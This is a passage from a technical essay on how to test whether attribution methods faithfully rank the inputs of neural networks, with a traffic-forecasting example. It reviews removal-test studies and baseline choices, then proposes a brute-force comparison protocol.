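| B | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The effects are shown as absolute values. Each change makes a different mast the most important. Setting traffic to zero ranks A first because A is always busy. Setting it to its usual level ranks B first because B is four times as busy as normal, and adding a fixed amount ranks C first because C has the largest weight. Ranking the masts by input size gives the right order for setting traffic to zero but the wrong top mast for the other two changes.

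None of the three answers is wrong. As before, zero corresponds to a broken mast and a fixed amount to an attack, while comparing with usual traffic shows why today's forecast differs from a normal day's. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a paper on regression in geoscience, describes attribution as ill-defined when no reference value is specified, even for very simple models.

According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), a black reference image can make an attribution method overrate white pixels and underrate black ones, even if the object is black. A removal test that also replaces pixels with black wouldn't reveal the error, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

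Zero can also have a meaning. Ancona and colleagues point out that a reference value has to be a possible input, so it could stand for either a real reading or a missing one. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) warns that a classifier may even have learned to associate zero with a particular class. In traffic data, zero could mean a quiet night or a broken mast, and a forecaster might react to both the same way.

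*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) proves that the best ranking depends on the replacement value, even for linear models. Each input stays replaced for all later steps, so inputs replaced earlier affect the output at more steps. The ranking that minimizes the average output therefore begins with the input whose replacement lowers the output most. If the replacement value is zero, this is the input with the highest value times weight, so gradient times input and integrated gradients are optimal.

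If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each input, the output changes on average by half the input's weight. This change doesn't depend on the input's size, and the paper concludes that the plain gradient is optimal. But adding positive noise to an input with a positive weight raises the output, so ranking by gradient is best only if the test rewards large changes in the output rather than a fall. Ranking by size has no advantage under either criterion.

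They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 replacements, including zero, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. Changing the replacement substantially changed how the methods ranked on deletion. A researcher who tried several replacements and reported only one could therefore make a favoured method look good.

### Inputs unlike the training data

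The insertion rankings were much more stable, but this wasn't a good sign. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were very unlike the training data, because insertion starts with an image in which everything has been replaced. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. Picard and colleagues think the insertion test mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image look more like the training data.

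They also found a trade-off, because the replacements that removed the most information also produced the images furthest from any training image in the network's internal representation. For most replacements, the network still confidently assigned a class to an image that contained only the replacement, so a patch that looks empty to people can still serve as evidence for a class.

The paper's solution is to construct an image that makes all activations before the final layer zero. This image removed more information than existing replacements while staying closer to the training data. But a new image has to be built for each network, and the paper acknowledges that the optimisation may not find the best one.

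Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much a crude replacement can hide. Their transformer classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without lesions. They ranked patches of 116 test scans with several attribution methods and at random, then removed the patches in four ways. The first two replaced patches with black or white, set 10 standard deviations below and above the average intensity, which is beyond anything in the test scans. The third replaced them with the lowest intensity in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded them from the transformer's computation.

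The table gives the network's average confidence during deletion, so lower is better. HiResCAM multiplies activations by their gradients, much like gradient times input.

| Replacement | Random | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Random minus Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
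| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With black patches, the methods were practically indistinguishable from random. The researchers think this is because such extreme values disrupt the network wherever they appear. Someone who had used only black patches could have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless, but with attention masking it was far better than random.

The paper also reports that the ranking of methods depended strongly on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, because they differed by at most 0.01 under any replacement and their confidence intervals overlapped. The change in the gap between Grad-CAM and random is much clearer.

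The third row is encouraging for traffic forecasting. Many forecasters aren't transformers, so they can't use attention masking, but most of the improvement came from choosing a replacement within the scan's own range. The equivalent for a mast would be a traffic volume it sometimes has.

### When random scores do well

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) compared ten attribution methods with random scores on three image datasets and three transformers. They found that random scores could do as well as advanced methods on common removal tests, and sometimes beat methods designed for transformers, including a version of LRP.

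In one example, the researchers divided a photograph's pixels into ten groups by score and removed the groups one after another. For two attribution methods and for random scores, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9. Confidence hardly changed after that because it was already near zero, so the rest of the test couldn't distinguish between the rankings.

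The order of removal mattered too. Integrated gradients did best on three tests that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, and worst on one that removed the lowest-scoring pixels first.

Wu and colleagues proposed removing each group separately while leaving the others in place. For every pair of groups, their measure, SaCo, adds the difference in score if removing the higher-scoring group has at least as large an effect as removing the other, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a result between −1 and 1, and random scores average about zero.

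SaCo can also rate input size as an attribution score. In the three-input model, contribution gets a SaCo of 1. Size ranks all three pairs in the wrong order, so the differences of 5, 9 and 4 all count against it and its SaCo is −1.

On one dataset, the best method scored 0.46 on SaCo with ten groups, while basic LRP scored only 0.01. If LRP and size had disagreed in those networks, LRP would have been a poor guide to which inputs mattered. But SaCo doesn't solve every problem with removal tests. It replaces pixels with the image's average, which could itself affect the results, and the best method's score fell from 0.60 with five groups to 0.37 with 20.

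Another approach is to train the network with some inputs missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the best-known early version, removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and retrains the network. Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. The study also included an edge filter, which is the same kind of control as input size because it depends only on the image.

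Retraining has a weakness, though, because the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. To avoid this, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (*F-Fidelity*, 2024) fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing. They then remove only a random portion of the top-ranked parts, never more than was missing during fine-tuning.

The F-Fidelity paper checked its test by adding increasing amounts of noise to attribution maps, so that the correct ranking of the maps was known. For Grad-CAM maps of one set of small photographs, the rank correlation should have been −1. It was 0.81 for plain removal and 0.99 for retraining, so both tests generally ranked the noisier maps as better. For F-Fidelity it was −0.60, which at least has the right sign.

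Results on time series were mixed. On data from activity sensors, all the tests ranked the maps perfectly when the researchers averaged over different amounts of removal. On data about mechanical faults, in a test that kept only the top-ranked inputs, the correlation should have been 1, but plain removal got 0.22 and F-Fidelity got 0.86. Plain removal may therefore be good enough for some forecasters, but it would be worth checking this with deliberately spoiled scores first. F-Fidelity tests a modified copy of the network, though, and the copy could rely on different inputs from the original.

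### Two reasonable tests can disagree

Even with a good replacement, there is more than one way to decide which inputs matter. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when the top inputs are removed, and sufficiency measures how little it falls when only those inputs remain. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

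Suppose we calculate a forecast by taking the larger of the traffic volumes at two neighbouring masts and adding the volume at a third. The volumes are 3, 3 and 1, so the forecast is 4. We want to know whether the first or the third mast is more important.

| Mast | Volume | Forecast without it | Forecast from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Removing the first mast does not change the forecast, because the second has the same traffic. The third mast is therefore more important by comprehensiveness, but the first is more important by sufficiency, because it alone gives most of the forecast. Size agrees with sufficiency but not with comprehensiveness, so calling size unfaithful would depend entirely on the choice of test.

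Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency should depend on what the explanation is for. An operator worried about a single broken mast needs comprehensiveness, while one who wants to collect data from fewer masts needs sufficiency.

### A test for one forecaster

None of the traffic studies compares volume, attribution and random choices on the same test. That comparison would show which reading of the mismatch is right for a particular forecaster.

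*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) provides a useful template. It ranks the segments of each time series once, then repeats the deletion test with different replacements, including zero and the training average for that position. Random and reversed rankings serve as controls. A version for a forecaster with 25 map cells could work like this:

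1. Choose the changes before seeing any results. Good candidates are zero, the cell's usual traffic at that hour, its traffic at the same hour on another day, and a fixed added amount.
2. Rank the cells by size, by distance from usual traffic, by gradient, by at least one contribution score and at random. Include a rule that always picks the central cell.
3. Apply each change to every cell in turn and record the absolute change in the forecast. This gives the brute-force ranking.
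4. Apply the same change to the top one, three and five cells of each ranking together.
5. Repeat this at many time steps, in many grids and in several retrained copies of the network.

Step 3 uses absolute changes because a forecast has no equivalent of the correct class, a difference between regression and classification that Higgs and colleagues note. A higher forecast isn't a better one, so the test should count rises as well as falls. Researchers interested in under-provision could report rises and falls separately.

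The test should change cells together when they share a mast, and record how far each altered grid is from the nearest grid in the training data. A replacement that always produces grids unlike the training data could hide real differences, as the black patches did in the MRI scans.

Two results would be especially useful. The first is how often each ranking's top cell is also the brute-force top cell, which random picks would achieve 4% of the time. The second is how much of the possible effect the ranking captures:

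captured share = (effect of the ranking's pick − average effect of a random pick) / (largest effect − average effect of a random pick)

The brute-force runs provide all these numbers for single cells, since the expected effect of a random pick is the average over the 25 cells. If a random cell changes the forecast by 2 units on average, the best cell by 10 and the busiest by 8, then picking by size captures 6 of the 8 units that the best pick gains over a random one, or 75%. This share can be high even when top-input agreement is low, because the busiest cell can change the forecast nearly as much as the best cell without being the best cell itself.

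### What the results would mean

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Size and attribution both come close to brute force | Size is good enough for this decision, and the original measure exaggerated the mismatch |
| Attribution comes close to brute force, and size doesn't | The network relies on inputs that size misses |
| Size comes closer to brute force than attribution does | The attribution is wrong, or answers a different question |
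| Neither beats random, but some cells have much larger effects than others | Neither is useful for this decision |
| All cells have about the same effect | Either the choice of cell hardly matters or the replacement is too crude |
| The best ranking changes with the replacement | The right ranking depends on the decision |

In the third case, the other replacements would help identify the problem. A contribution score that does poorly with equal injections but well with zero still works, but it is unsuited to a question about sensitivity.

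A failure to beat random can also mean that the test was too small. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) ran a deletion test on microscope images of rock, using random deletion orders as a control. For one type of image, random removal scored 0.145. One attribution method scored 0.031 more, and Grad-CAM only 0.005 more. According to the paper, the results neither establish a ranking of the methods nor show that any is equivalent to random. To show that size is as good as attribution, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

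Averages can hide a lot of variation too. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) compared attribution with random order on 30 series of grocery sales. Attribution was better on average, by 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, but the standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.44. If the differences followed a bell curve, attribution would have done worse than random on about 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion. The study didn't test whether choosing the days with the highest sales would have worked as well.

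One remedy is to report how often a ranking beats a random one, as well as by how much. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) does this, finding that attribution beat random rankings on 91% of targets in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. The same paper cites a proof that integrated gradients and SHAP can fail to beat random guessing at specific tasks, such as finding features that a model shouldn't rely on. A score that does well on a removal test may therefore not be useful for a different decision.

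### Using size as a first screening

Size could be useful even if the top cell by size is often not the most influential one. Suppose an operator ranks 25 cells by size, discards the bottom 15, and tests the remaining ten by brute force. This reduces the number of altered runs by 60%. It works as long as the most influential cell is among those ten, which would happen 40% of the time if size were unrelated to influence.

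The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a miss would do. An engineer looking for a few cells to study might accept missing the top cell 10% of the time, while an operator defending the network against attacks might not. Both should measure the failure rate using the kind of change they care about. Small cells are safe to discard when the change sets cells to zero and no gradient is extreme, but not when an attacker can add the same amount to any cell.

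They should also replace all the discarded cells at once. In the example with two equally busy masts, removing either one had no effect, but removing both would have lowered the forecast from 4 to 1. Discarded cells can be redundant in the same way, or have small effects that add up. Replacing 15 cells chosen at random would show how much change to expect without the screening.

This test requires running the network, so it can't help someone without access to the network or a good copy. But the operator can run the test once, then use size for later forecasts or share the result with people who have only the traffic data. This is reasonable while the network and the traffic patterns stay the same, but the operator would have to repeat the test after retraining.
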